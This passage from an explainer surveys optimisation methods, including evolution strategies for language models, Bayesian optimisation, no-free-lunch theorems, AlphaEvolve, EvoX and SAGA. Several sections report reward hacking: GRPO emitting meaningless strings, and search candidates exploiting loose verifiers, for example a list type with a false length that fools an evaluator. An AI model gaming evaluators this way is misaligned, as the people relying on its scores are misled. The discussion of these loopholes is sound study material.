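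The difference is clearest in the smallest model, which began at 0.1%. The policy-gradient methods got it no higher than 0.5%, while the evolution strategy reached 14.4%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that changing the weights may create a better model to build on, whereas a policy gradient depends on the existing model producing a good answer.

Qiu and colleagues also trained a model to give short answers, rewarding it only for brevity. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak or absent, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, which is reward hacking. The evolution strategy didn't do this, even though it had no such penalty. But this was one task with four runs per setting, and the researchers present their explanation as a hypothesis.

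A later comparison was less favourable to the evolution strategy. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems, giving GRPO and the evolution strategy the same amount of computation. GRPO improved single-answer accuracy more on average, but the evolution strategy did better on a measure that counts a question as solved if any of 16 or 32 attempts is right. In the easier of two training set-ups, GRPO lowered the model's scores on both the 16-attempt and 32-attempt measures in 15 of 18 comparisons.

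The two measures can give very different results. A model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest scores 50% with either one attempt or sixteen, while a model with a 20% chance on every question scores 20% with one attempt and 97% with sixteen. The second model is more useful if a checker can pick out the right answer, but the first is better for a user who sees only one answer. Which search procedure is better therefore depends on the objective people choose for the comparison.

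Ba and colleagues also address a report that evolution strategies make models forget earlier skills. They found that most of the changes to the weights had little effect, and that models largely kept their other skills with suitable settings. They attribute the earlier result to training too closely to a small set of examples.

Evolution strategies save memory because they don't store values for a backward pass, but every variant needs its own noise. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, that means almost 17 million random numbers per variant. Sarkar and colleagues instead multiply one random column by one random row, which takes 8,192 numbers. Their method, EGGROLL, made training about a hundred times faster when models had billions of weights and populations were large. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) finds that this shortcut keeps nearly all the efficiency of full noise when the matrices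 are wide.

The saving let Sarkar and colleagues use populations of up to 1,048,576 and train a small language model from scratch using only whole numbers, which backpropagation handles badly. The model's loss was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a network they trained by backpropagation. That network had a different architecture and used plain gradient descent, so the result doesn't show that evolution could replace AdamW or Muon for training from scratch.

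Trying more candidates doesn't always help. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested between 100 and 5,000 random changes to a three-billion-weight model. On one task the gain levelled off after 1,000, and on school mathematics it was highest at 500.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores from all past trials. The model gives each untested candidate a predicted score and a margin of uncertainty. The computer uses these to choose the next trial, then refits the model. Google's cookie experiment used this method.

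A simpler fitted model shows why this can save so many trials. Suppose the baker assumes that the taste score is a smooth hill, with one squared term for each input and no interaction between them. This formula has five unknown numbers, so five well-chosen loaves are enough to find them. With no salt, rising times of 0, 1 and 2 hours score 41, 46 and 49. The gains shrink from 5 to 3, so the next two changes will be 1 and −1, which puts the peak at three hours. With no rising time, 0, 1 and 2 grams of salt score 41, 59 and 73, and the same reasoning puts the peak at five grams. The baker uses these two values for the sixth loaf, which gets a perfect score.

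The saving comes entirely from the assumption about the shape. With the new flour, rising times of 1, 2 and 3 hours score 92, 95 and 96. The same formula would put the peak at 3 hours and predict a score of 80 at 7 hours, where the real score is 99.

Bayesian optimisation reduces this danger by using more flexible models and by keeping track of what they don't know. A common way to choose the next candidate is expected improvement, the average number of points by which it would beat the best score so far, counting zero if it doesn't:

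expected improvement = average of max(0, score − best so far)

If the model's uncertainty about a candidate follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, this becomes

(μ − best) × Φ(z) + s × φ(z), where z = (μ − best)/s

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the area under it to the left of z. Suppose the best loaf so far scores 92. The model predicts 93 for recipe A, with a standard deviation of 1, and 90 for recipe B, with a standard deviation of 6. Recipe A has an 84% chance of beating 92 and B only 37%. But the computer proposes B, because B might score well above 92, which makes its expected improvement 1.53 points, compared with 1.08 for A.

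Fitting the model and choosing the next candidate take time. Laskaris and colleagues gave each method 400 tests per run on problems with 4 to 30 inputs. An established Bayesian method took about 60 times as long as the best new algorithm on the 12 artificial problems, and was not significantly more accurate on any of them. (A language model wrote the new algorithm, an approach the next section covers.) The extra time matters a great deal if a test takes a millisecond, but would hardly matter if each test meant baking a loaf.

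### The no-free-lunch theorem

Bayesian optimisation needed the fewest loaves in the bakery only because its model suited bread. Wolpert and Macready proved a general result of this kind. They consider a finite search space and a finite set of possible scores, and procedures that learn about the objective only by testing candidates. They don't count repeated tests of the same candidate. For any two such procedures a₁ and a₂, and any number of tests m,

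Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

The sum runs over all possible functions f, and P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that procedure a obtains the list of scores d in its first m tests on f. Averaged over all possible functions, every procedure is equally likely to produce any given list of scores, so all procedures do equally well on any measure of performance that depends only on those scores. The theorem does not cover other measures, such as computing time.

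A small case shows why. With three recipes and scores of 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions. Whichever two recipes the baker tests, both score 0 in two of the eight functions, so the baker finds a good loaf in the other six. A cleverer rule for picking the second recipe can't change this, because after the first result, each untested recipe scores 1 in half of the remaining functions.

On average over all functions, then, hill climbing does no better than random search, or even than a procedure designed to move downhill. Nesterov's opponent, from the first section, limits what a search can guarantee in the worst case, whereas this theorem is about the average.

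The usual reply is that nobody needs to optimise all possible functions. With 121 recipes and whole-number scores from 0 to 100, there are more than 10²⁴² functions, and in nearly all of them a recipe's score is unrelated to its neighbours' scores. McDermott (2019) argues in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* that real problems have structure and that general-purpose methods may already suit that structure.

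Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, prove that if some functions are more likely than others, the result still holds exactly when every way of shuffling the same scores among the candidates is equally likely. For the bakery, a smooth hill would have to be no more likely than any random scattering of the same 121 scores over the recipes. Even a mild rule, such as the best recipe never being next to the worst, breaks this condition.

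In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) accepts that real problems aren't drawn evenly from all possible problems but denies that this settles which procedure to use. He points out that a procedure does well only if it matches the problems it is used on, and knowing that those problems have some structure doesn't show that it does. Hill climbing, for example, would do badly on structured problems where scores reliably fall just before the best candidate.

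The two positions are compatible. McDermott is right that the theorem gives no reason to expect hill climbing to fail on bread, but its success there does depend on the assumption that similar recipes taste similar, as Wolpert says. Anyone who claims that a new optimiser is "the best" therefore needs to say for what kind of problem. A good result on a few test problems is weak evidence about problems of a different kind.

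### Choosing a procedure

The choice of method depends mainly on whether slopes are available, how much time or money each trial takes, and how many inputs there are. The boundaries in this table are rough.

| Slopes | Cost per trial | Inputs | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | any | up to billions | gradient descent |
| None | hours of work or expensive materials | up to a few dozen | Bayesian optimisation |
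| None | a fraction of a second | any number, including discrete choices | hill climbing with restarts, or simulated annealing |
| None | low enough for thousands of trials | many, with parts that can be recombined | an evolutionary algorithm |
| None for the score | one or more runs of a neural network | billions of weights | policy gradients, or an evolution strategy |

Working out how many trials are feasible helps in choosing a search method. If the plant company has a week and each test takes ten minutes, it can run about a thousand tests one after another. That is plenty for tuning five settings with a Bayesian method, but few for an evolutionary algorithm that produces hundreds of candidates per generation. With a hundred computers, the company could run 100,000 tests. Evolutionary algorithms can easily use the extra machines because the candidates in a generation don't depend on one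 another. Standard Bayesian optimisation benefits less because it uses the results of earlier trials to choose each new one.

Combining methods may work better than using one alone. The company could use random search to find a promising region and then climb from the best point. Ba and colleagues tried GRPO and an evolution strategy one after the other, in both orders, to combine GRPO's better single answers with the evolution strategy's wider range of solved problems.

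Whichever method the company chooses, it should also run random search with the same number of trials. Wolpert and Macready propose random search as one of several benchmarks a method should beat before anyone claims it suits the problem. If a sophisticated method finds nothing better than random search does, its assumptions probably don't fit the problem, and the company can drop it.

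## Searching with a language model that proposes the candidates

The fast algorithm that Laskaris and colleagues compared with a Bayesian method came from an evolutionary search in which a language model wrote the candidates. Random changes usually break a program, so researchers used to write mutation rules by hand, but good rules are hard to design.

A language model can change several lines of a program at once so that they still fit together, and it can use what it learned from its training text. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a program that trains a network to recognise images. The language model writes that the network is rather small, adds layers, and replaces the Adam optimiser with AdamW because AdamW is usually better. Random mutation would almost never produce that combination.

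A search can also work on programs that generate the candidates instead of on the candidates themselves. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, describe the problem of drawing as many links as possible between 50 points without creating a closed loop of three or four links. An ordinary hill climber adds or removes one link at a time, but one can instead search through programs that draw the links. The best network is highly regular, so a short program can describe it, while many of the messy networks where a hill climber gets stuck may have no short description. Calling a language model takes far more computation than changing a link, but the search may need thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates.

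### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind introduced this approach to mathematics in 2023 with FunSearch. It found better rules for packing items into bins and new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line. FunSearch could change only one Python function of 10 to 20 lines. It needed millions of proposals from a small language model, and a larger model didn't help.

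AlphaEvolve, the 2025 successor to FunSearch, can change hundreds of lines across a whole file, in any programming language. According to Novikov and colleagues, who built it, thousands of proposals are enough, and better language models improve the results. Needing fewer proposals also makes slow tests practical. FunSearch needed each test to finish within 20 minutes on one processor, whereas AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing time on a single candidate.

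### One round of AlphaEvolve

A person writes the initial program, which must be complete but can be crude, with functions that simply return a constant. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* calls for code that already works correctly and only needs to perform better. Special comments mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change. In the image-recognition example, these blocks contain the network and its training settings, while the function that computes the score is outside them.

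The software then builds a prompt from one program in its database, called the parent, and a few other programs that did well, with their scores. In the example, an earlier program classified 79.6% of the images correctly and the parent 86.2%. Averaging these results with a second measure gave total scores of 0.513 and 0.624. The person can add equations, research papers or advice to the prompt. AlphaEvolve can also ask the language model to suggest better instructions, which it evolves in a separate database.

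The language model replies with a list of edits. Each edit contains an exact passage from the parent program and its replacement, and the rest of the program stays the same. If the program is short, the model can rewrite all of it. Novikov and colleagues used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick proposals and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

Next, the software applies the edits and sends the new program to the evaluator, which usually runs easy tests before hard ones. Novikov and colleagues sometimes had a language model grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as simplicity. Google Cloud now advises its customers against using a language model as a grader during a search.

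The new program goes into the database with its scores. If the database kept only the highest scorers, it would soon fill up with near-copies of one program. AlphaEvolve therefore borrows from two older methods. One, called MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions length and complexity as characteristics that can define the kinds. The other method keeps several populations that evolve largely apart, so that near-copies of one successful program can't fill them all. Once the new program is stored, the software picks another parent and begins the next round.

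Novikov and colleagues tested whether evolution adds anything to what the language model can do alone by giving the model the same initial program every time instead of its earlier successes. Results got clearly worse on both problems they tried. On one of them, replacing the mixture of models with a single small one also made results worse. They ran each version three times.

### Programs that search

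Georgiev and colleagues began by having AlphaEvolve write mathematical objects directly, so each slow call to the language model produced just one object to test. They got much better results by having it write programs that search for the object. Each program starts from the best object found so far, runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and gets the score of the best object it finds. One call to the language model can then lead to millions of quick tests.

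This is a search inside a search, like the baker's inner search for the right amount of salt. It also lets the method change along the way. Programs that make big, rough improvements do well at first, and programs that make fine adjustments take over later. But the final object comes from a chain of specialised programs, so it may be hard to say how the search found it.

Georgiev and colleagues also tried a harder task, in which AlphaEvolve writes one program that must work for every size of a problem. They score the program on many sizes and hope it captures a general pattern. In one case it did, producing a construction for a problem in finite geometry. A second AI system proved the construction correct, and a third turned the proof into a form a computer could check.

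On one simple problem, a small language model beat the published record in a search that cost a few dollars. It needed about twice as many calls as a large model, but each of its tokens cost 15 to 30 times less. On a harder problem, the small model never found the most elaborate constructions. Mixing in a small model sometimes worked better than using only large ones, perhaps because its odd suggestions added variety.

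### What AlphaEvolve found

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Georgiev and colleagues later extended the list to 67. The table gives some of the improvements from both papers.

| Problem | Best result before | AlphaEvolve | Better is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplications needed for two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 49 | 48 | lower |
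| Multiplications needed for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 6 matrix | 93 | 90 | lower |
| Equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | higher |
| Bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | lower |
| Bound in a problem about sets of differences | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | lower |

The first row received the most attention. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4 × 4 matrices. Saving one more sounds trivial, but a computer can divide a large matrix into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, then divide each block again. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, there are six levels of division, and 48⁶ is about 12% smaller than 49⁶. (The actual saving in time would also depend on the additions and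 on moving data around.)

AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method by improving a program that searches for such methods, rather than by writing the method directly. The initial program was a standard gradient search using Adam. One improved version, the product of 15 mutations, used AdamW, added random noise and had a different loss. The new loss penalised numbers that were far from a whole or half number, because the evaluator rounded every number to the nearest whole or half to make sure the method was exact before counting multiplications. AlphaEvolve changed the loss of this inner search, while the score that people had chosen for the outer search stayed the same.

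Google has also used AlphaEvolve to decide which of its own machines should run each job. People built a simulator that replayed past workloads, and AlphaEvolve evolved a formula of a few lines. The formula beat the existing one on recent workloads that the search had not used. After Google deployed it, measurements showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise have sat idle. Another search made an important part of the code for training Gemini 23% faster. That part accounts for roughly a twentieth of the total training time, so the total fell by only 1%.

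These are Google's measurements of its own system, but others can easily check the mathematical results, for example by counting the 593 spheres and verifying that they don't overlap.

### How much the experts contributed

The initial programs for the mathematical problems were mostly simple, and Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours. Their advice could still make a great difference. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the record for sets of differences until they gave it code for a known construction. In a problem about points and lines, it failed to find sets of the smallest size they had in mind until they told it in the prompt that a smaller set was possible, and how small.

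They also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. This is their impression from many runs rather than a controlled experiment, but the individual cases support it.

Competition also helped. On one problem where higher is better, a quick AlphaEvolve run raised the record from 0.889 to 0.896. Two other researchers then reached 0.902 with gradient methods. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve again for longer. After a few hours it also found that gradient methods work well on this problem, and it eventually reached 0.961.

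In at least one case, AlphaEvolve's results exposed an error by the experts using it. Georgiev and colleagues expected it to confirm their description of which pairs of numbers satisfy a certain inequality, but it kept failing to rule out some pairs they thought impossible. They had overlooked a consequence of one of their conditions.

AlphaEvolve failed on many problems. It found no counterexample to several famous conjectures, though these may be true. On one problem with a known answer of about 1.568, it reached only 1.508 without hints. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that it is good at finding constructions that mathematicians could have found with enough time and effort, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. It also works much better when the score changes smoothly. Because it searches for examples, it can show that 593 spheres fit but cannot rule out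 594.

### Loose verifiers

In mathematics, people often call the evaluator a verifier, because it checks whether a candidate meets the problem's conditions. Even experts wrote verifiers that had loopholes.

The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues attempted was to find a function whose score depended on integrals, or areas under curves. A computer usually estimates an integral from the height of the curve at a limited number of points, which works well for smooth curves. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and sooner or later it always found one so irregular that the estimate was badly wrong and the score impossibly high. They say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width. The computer can integrate these exactly, so there would be no estimation error to exploit.

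A verifier can also accept an invalid candidate when a condition must hold everywhere but the verifier checks it only at certain points. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the verifier checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function (x − 0.22)(x − 0.28) passes because it is negative only between 0.22 and 0.28. A finer grid would catch this function but could still miss one with a narrower dip.

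Rounding errors can also make an invalid candidate look valid, because computers normally store numbers to only about 16 digits. In one set of experiments, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast verifier that used ordinary numbers with a slower one that used exact fractions. For a related problem in higher dimensions, they had to use extra digits and exact fractions. For the touching spheres, they accepted a total overlap of less than about 10⁻²⁰, because a mathematical argument guarantees that an exact solution exists nearby when the overlap is that small.

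In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) show how much of this work falls to users. Google DeepMind gave 11 outside mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months, and they ran more than 2,300 experiments, an average of over 200 each. AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluator, but a candidate can still mislead the evaluator through what it returns. One participant described a program that defined its own type of list with a false measure of length, so an evaluator that checked the list's length would get the wrong value.

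The set-up software included a second AI system that looked for known loopholes before a search began. It caught many common ones, but new ones kept appearing. One participant said that when a search seemed to be doing well, it was often cheating. Participants learned to start with short runs, look at pictures of the best candidates, change the evaluator and start again. They began searches lasting days only after several such rounds.

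Bäuerle and colleagues conclude that users rarely know their full objective at the start and discover it by watching what goes wrong. They work for the company that makes AlphaEvolve and studied only 11 people, all working on mathematics. But their finding matches Georgiev and colleagues' experience with their first problem, and objectives should be easier to specify in mathematics than in most fields, since its goals are unusually precise.

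### Karpathy's autoresearch

Autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, applies the idea to training a language model. It is much simpler than AlphaEvolve, with an agent that works on a single program instead of a database of programs.

The agent may edit train.py, which contains the training code, but not prepare.py, which contains the fixed measurement. The person writes instructions for the agent in program.md.

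Each training run lasts five minutes, which allows 12 experiments an hour, or almost a hundred in an eight-hour night. The time limit affects which changes win. If a change makes each training step more useful but twice as long, the run gets only half as many steps, so the improvement has to make up for the lost steps. The best program may also differ on a faster computer, or for a run that lasts a week.

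The score is the number of bits per byte, and lower is better. The next-token loss described earlier is an average per token, measured in units called nats because it uses natural logarithms. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits, and dividing by the average length of a token gives a figure per byte of text:

bits per byte = (nats per token) / (0.693 × bytes per token)

A loss of 2.8 nats per token, with tokens that average 4 bytes, gives 2.8/(0.693 × 4), or about 1.01 bits per byte. Suppose another model splits the same text into tokens averaging 5 bytes and has a loss of 3.3. Its loss per token is higher because each token contains more text to predict, but it scores 0.95 bits per byte and is the better model. Bits per byte allows a fair comparison between models that split the text differently.

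The winning score may be partly luck, so a person should test the final program again on fresh text.

Karpathy's claim that the method works for any metric applies only to metrics that are reasonably efficient to evaluate. A hundred experiments take about eight hours at five minutes each, but would take more than three months at a day each. Many goals in medicine or education would take years to measure even once, and using a faster proxy would bring back all the problems of choosing a proxy.

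### Anthropic's speed-up test

Anthropic gives its models a fixed test of this kind, which requires making a piece of code run faster. Its model achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and a newer one achieved about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

If the original code took 52 minutes, the 2025 model's version would take about 17 minutes, the person's 13 minutes and the 2026 model's one minute. That is a large improvement between the two models in less than a year. The person's fourfold speedup is what someone can achieve in a working day or less, and a person with a month might get much further, so these times don't show that the newer model is 13 times as good as a skilled programmer.

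The test also suits this kind of search very well, because running time is easy to measure and small improvements show up in the score. Anthropic set both the goal and the metric in advance, so the result shows how well a model can improve a given score but not whether it could have chosen something worth improving.

### EvoX and the search procedure

In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes the candidates, but its designers set the rules for choosing parents and examples. In *EvoX*, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) let a language model set those rules too.

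EvoX has two loops. In the inner loop, a language model proposes solutions much as in AlphaEvolve. A search strategy, which is a small program, decides which earlier solution to change, which others to show the model as inspiration, and whether to ask for a small refinement, a major redesign or a change of any kind. The outer loop checks progress after every ten proposals in a run of 100. If the best score has hardly improved, GPT-5 writes a new strategy. It has access to the results of earlier strategies and a summary of the current solutions, including how varied their scores are. The solutions stay in the database when the strategy changes.

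To compare strategies, EvoX scores each one on the progress made while it was in charge:

J = (end − start) × log(1 + start) / √W

Here start and end are the best solution scores before and after, and W is the number of proposals. The logarithm makes a gain count for more when the starting score is high, where progress is usually harder. With W = 10, a gain of 0.119 gives J = 0.016 from a starting score of 0.53, 0.007 from 0.2, and 0 from a starting score of zero, since log 1 = 0. Liu and colleagues chose this formula, and a different one could favour different strategies.

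One of their tasks was to write a program that removes noise from a changing signal. The score combined four aims, including smoothness and a short delay. EvoX started by choosing parents at random and soon stalled. After 20 proposals it switched to refining the best program, which didn't help because that program was too simple. After 40 it combined programs that were good at different aims, and the score rose by 0.119. From 60 it favoured neglected programs and major redesigns, which added 0.056. After 90 it made small refinements, which added 0.022. The final score was 34% higher than the one from choosing at random throughout.

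Liu and colleagues tested EvoX on 196 tasks in mathematics, computer systems and programming. On 172 programming problems, where a score of 100 matches the best known solution, its median score was 75.5, compared with 56.2 for the best of three similar systems whose code is public. It equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of seven mathematical tasks, sometimes by a tiny margin, such as 2.636 to 2.635 for packing circles into a square. Nobody outside Google knows how many proposals AlphaEvolve used, so these results are weak evidence of which system searches more efficiently.

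Comparing EvoX with a version that kept choosing parents at random is more informative, because it isolates the effect of changing the strategy. Liu and colleagues report this comparison for 14 tasks with two language models each, and EvoX had the better average in 26 of the 28 cases. In one of the exceptions, a database task with Gemini 3.0 Pro, random choice averaged 0.738 and EvoX 0.728, and random choice also beat all three rival systems. It may hardly matter which earlier programs a language model is given if the model is strong enough.

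Many of the 26 wins are small, and each average comes from only three runs. For the noise-removal task, Liu and colleagues also give EvoX's average with GPT-5 inconsistently, as 0.711 in one place and 0.658 in another. A rival system, GEPA, scored 0.689, so EvoX comes either first or second. With Gemini 3.0 Pro, EvoX has a clear lead on that task, at 0.735 to 0.617. The results are good evidence that changing the strategy during a search helps, but weaker evidence for any particular size of the benefit.

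EvoX automates part of the choice that the previous section left to people, but its evaluator stays fixed. The instructions to GPT-5 allow a strategy to read the scores but not to modify them. People also set the number of proposals, the three kinds of change available to a strategy, and the formula for J. If a strategy raised the scores by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, EvoX would therefore treat it as a good strategy and build on it.

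## Letting a system write its own objective

Unlike EvoX, some systems write or revise objectives themselves. In the four cases below, people still supplied a higher-level goal or score.

### Eureka and DiscoRL

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) was an early case. A robot that learns from rewards needs a formula for the reward, which engineers usually write as code. Eureka used a language model, GPT-4, to write the formula instead. GPT-4 received the code of a simulator and a short description of a task, such as spinning a pen in a robot hand, and wrote several reward functions. The software trained a simulated robot with each one, measured how well the robot did the task, and sent the results back to GPT-4, which wrote improved versions. On 83% of 29 tasks, the resulting robots did better than robots trained with rewards written by human experts.

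Eureka had a measure of how well a robot did the task, but such measures are often too coarse to learn from. A hand that drops the pen at once and a hand that almost turns it both count as failures, so training gets no signal that the second was better. The reward functions that GPT-4 wrote could give credit for partial progress. People wrote the measure used to pick the best reward function, and supplied the simulator and the task.

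DiscoRL, from Google DeepMind, automates the design of the learning rule, the formula that turns experience into changes to a network's weights. Researchers normally design these rules by hand, as they did with policy gradients. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) used a neural network as the rule instead. It takes a game-playing network's actions and the rewards that followed, and outputs targets for training that network. Many game-playing networks learn this way at once, and gradient steps adjust the rule network to raise their scores.

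A rule discovered on 57 Atari games beat the leading hand-designed rules on those games and also worked well on games not used in the search. In effect, the second network produced the loss that the players were trained to minimise. The researchers still chose the overall objective, which was to maximise the points awarded by the games.

### SAGA's two loops

Eureka and DiscoRL both rely on a final score that a computer can calculate. In drug design, the result that matters comes from a laboratory, so chemists search with proxies and revise them when the candidates look wrong. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGA, a system that automates this revision.

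The user writes a goal in words, such as a new antibiotic that is potent, safe and possible to make. The user can also supply background information, starting objectives and starting candidates. SAGA then repeats an outer loop with four parts, most of which run on language models:

1. The planner compares the current results with the goal and proposes objectives, with weights if needed.
2. The implementer turns each new objective into code. It looks for suitable methods and software online, then tests the code. If it can't find a reliable way to compute an objective, it asks the planner to revise the plan.
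3. The optimiser searches for candidates that score well. This is the inner loop, and by default it is an evolutionary search in which a language model proposes the candidates.
4. The analyser looks at how the scores have changed, examines individual candidates and writes a report for the planner. It can also stop the search if the candidates meet the goal.

The system has three modes, which differ in how much people take part. In co-pilot mode, scientists review the planner's objectives and the analyser's reports, and can accept or change them. In semi-pilot mode, they comment only on the reports, and the planner uses those comments to choose the next objectives. In autopilot mode, nobody intervenes once the run has begun. Du and colleagues recommend autopilot for cases where people have specified the constraints well and already trust the system.

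### Designing antibiotics with SAGA

In the search for antibiotics that kill the bacterium *E. coli*, SAGA multiplied the scores for the separate objectives instead of adding them, which makes it hard to neglect any one objective. Adding would give a molecule that scores 0.9 for activity and 0.1 for safety the same total as one that scores 0.5 for both, but multiplying gives the first 0.09 and the second 0.25.

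Multiplying does not protect against a concern that isn't on the list. In the autopilot run, the analyser reported that the more active molecules tended to be less drug-like (their general chemical properties were less typical of medicines) and that many top candidates contained chemical groups that the body tends to break down quickly. In response, the planner added one objective for stability in the body and another for drug-likeness, and later candidates moved towards being both active and drug-like. Experts later examined the stability objective and found it correct.

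Du and colleagues compared this with running the optimiser alone on the starting objectives. With those objectives fixed, the optimiser pushed predicted activity too far, and its molecules were much less drug-like. All three modes of SAGA achieved a better balance on evaluation metrics withheld from the system during the search.

This shows that adding the missing objectives helped, but the fixed search started with a weak set. It lost on drug-likeness, which was part of the researchers' evaluation but not one of the search's objectives. A chemist might have included it from the start. Du and colleagues also gave SAGA's objectives to REINVENT4, an established program for designing molecules, and its results improved too. At least part of the benefit therefore came from having a better list, whoever wrote it. How much of the list SAGA contributed is slightly unclear, because Du and colleagues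 include ease of synthesis among the starting objectives in one description of the experiment but not in another.

The laboratory tests are stronger evidence, since SAGA's scoring code did not affect whether bacteria grew. Chemists made SAGA's top 28 molecules. Four reduced bacterial growth by more than 80% at 128 micrograms per millilitre when combined with a substance that makes the bacteria's outer membrane easier to get through. The most potent stopped growth at 16 micrograms per millilitre, and the other three needed 128.

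Only one of the four, compound 8, also had minimal toxicity to two types of human cell at the dose that stopped the bacteria. (Du and colleagues call its toxicity minimal in the results but say elsewhere that it had none.) It was one of the three weaker compounds. It is very different from existing antibiotics: its similarity score is 0.28, and researchers commonly treat anything below 0.4 as new. Du and colleagues present it as a starting point and say it needs to become more potent and better at entering bacteria. One such molecule out of 28 is a useful result at this early stage. But SAGA produced all 28, so the tests can't show whether a fixed objective would have produced fewer.

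### SAGA on other problems

A second laboratory test gives more direct evidence about the objective. SAGA designed nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins) to attach to a protein that tumours use to evade the immune system. Protein designers have many computer scores for predicting whether a nanobody will attach, but nobody knows in advance how to combine them. The researchers gave SAGA the usual scores, and it changed their weights and added objectives as it went.

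Of 24 nanobodies tested, three attached to the target. SAGA's combined score ranked these three significantly higher than the other 21 (p = 0.03), while none of the individual scores did so at the usual threshold of 0.05. But with only three successes, the result could lose its significance if one of them had ranked a few places lower.

In a chemical engineering task, a search that maximised only the purity of the product added equipment that did not improve it, because the objective did not penalise the expense. SAGA added objectives for cost and complexity and found simpler designs. Scores on individual objectives varied more when people were less involved, because the designs depended heavily on the weight given to each objective. In a DNA sequence task, by contrast, autopilot did about as well overall as the modes with human advice.

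It can be hard to tell which objectives came from the system. For a task on magnets that avoid scarce materials, Du and colleagues credit SAGA with setting sensible limits, such as a supply-risk score below 1,500, but that limit also appears in their own specification of the task. SAGA's contribution is clearer in semi-pilot mode, where it introduced a different index that directly penalises rare-earth elements and may work better than the supply-risk score people had specified.

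In every task, people wrote the goal, chose the metrics for judging the results, and decided what kind of thing to design. SAGA searched for small molecules because the task called for them. Du and colleagues acknowledge that it couldn't start from a disease and decide whether to treat it with a small molecule or an antibody. SAGA also depends on objectives that a computer can calculate.

### Voting on objectives in the 3-SAT study

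SAGA's fixed-objective comparison did not show how well a good objective from an expert would have done. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) tested this in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* using 3-SAT, a problem where the task is to set each variable to true or false so that a long list of conditions is satisfied. Each condition involves three variables, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", and any one of the three is enough. With 2,560 variables, the study's problems have about 11,000 conditions. Each problem was built around a hidden solution, so a solution always exists.

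The system searched for better solvers, which are programs that find such solutions. A single answer is easy to check, but a solver is hard to evaluate because tests on large problems take a lot of computing time, and a solver that is quick with 100 variables may be very slow with 1,000. The search therefore needed a proxy that predicts performance on large problems from faster tests.

Four agents, all running on GPT-5.2, shared the work. One wrote objectives, one planned research directions, one wrote solver code, and one reviewed the objectives and the overall strategy. The search produced 414 solver designs and used 42 objectives. The language model wrote most of these, but an expert supplied the first.

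Instead of trusting one objective, the system let all of them vote, and objectives that agreed with the others got more votes. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings one pair at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. The weight of an objective is then proportional to

max(median τ with the other objectives, 0) × 0.9^age

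where age is the number of rounds between its creation and that of the newest objective. An objective ten rounds older than another with the same agreement gets about 35% as much weight.

Suppose four tasters, all hired at the same time, rank four loaves:

| Taster | Ranking, best first | Median τ with the others | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | A, C, B, D | 0.33 | 0.25 |
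| 3 | D, C, B, A | −0.67 | 0 |
| 4 | A, B, D, C | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Tasters 1 and 2 agree on five of the six pairs, so their τ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Taster 3 disagrees with everyone and gets no weight. The weighted average of the rankings puts A first and D last.

This works well if taster 3 has a cold, but if the other three do, the method ignores the only reliable taster. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they let the reviewing agent raise or lower the weights. During the search, the agent reduced the influence of early objectives that extrapolated from small problems and favoured those that rewarded solving large ones. But it runs on the same language model that wrote most of the objectives, so it may share their errors.

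### A 38-fold gain and the expert's objective

The winning solver, design 340, was far faster on new problems than a tuned version of the solver that the search started from:

| Variables | Median steps, tuned starting solver | Median steps, design 340 | Reduction |
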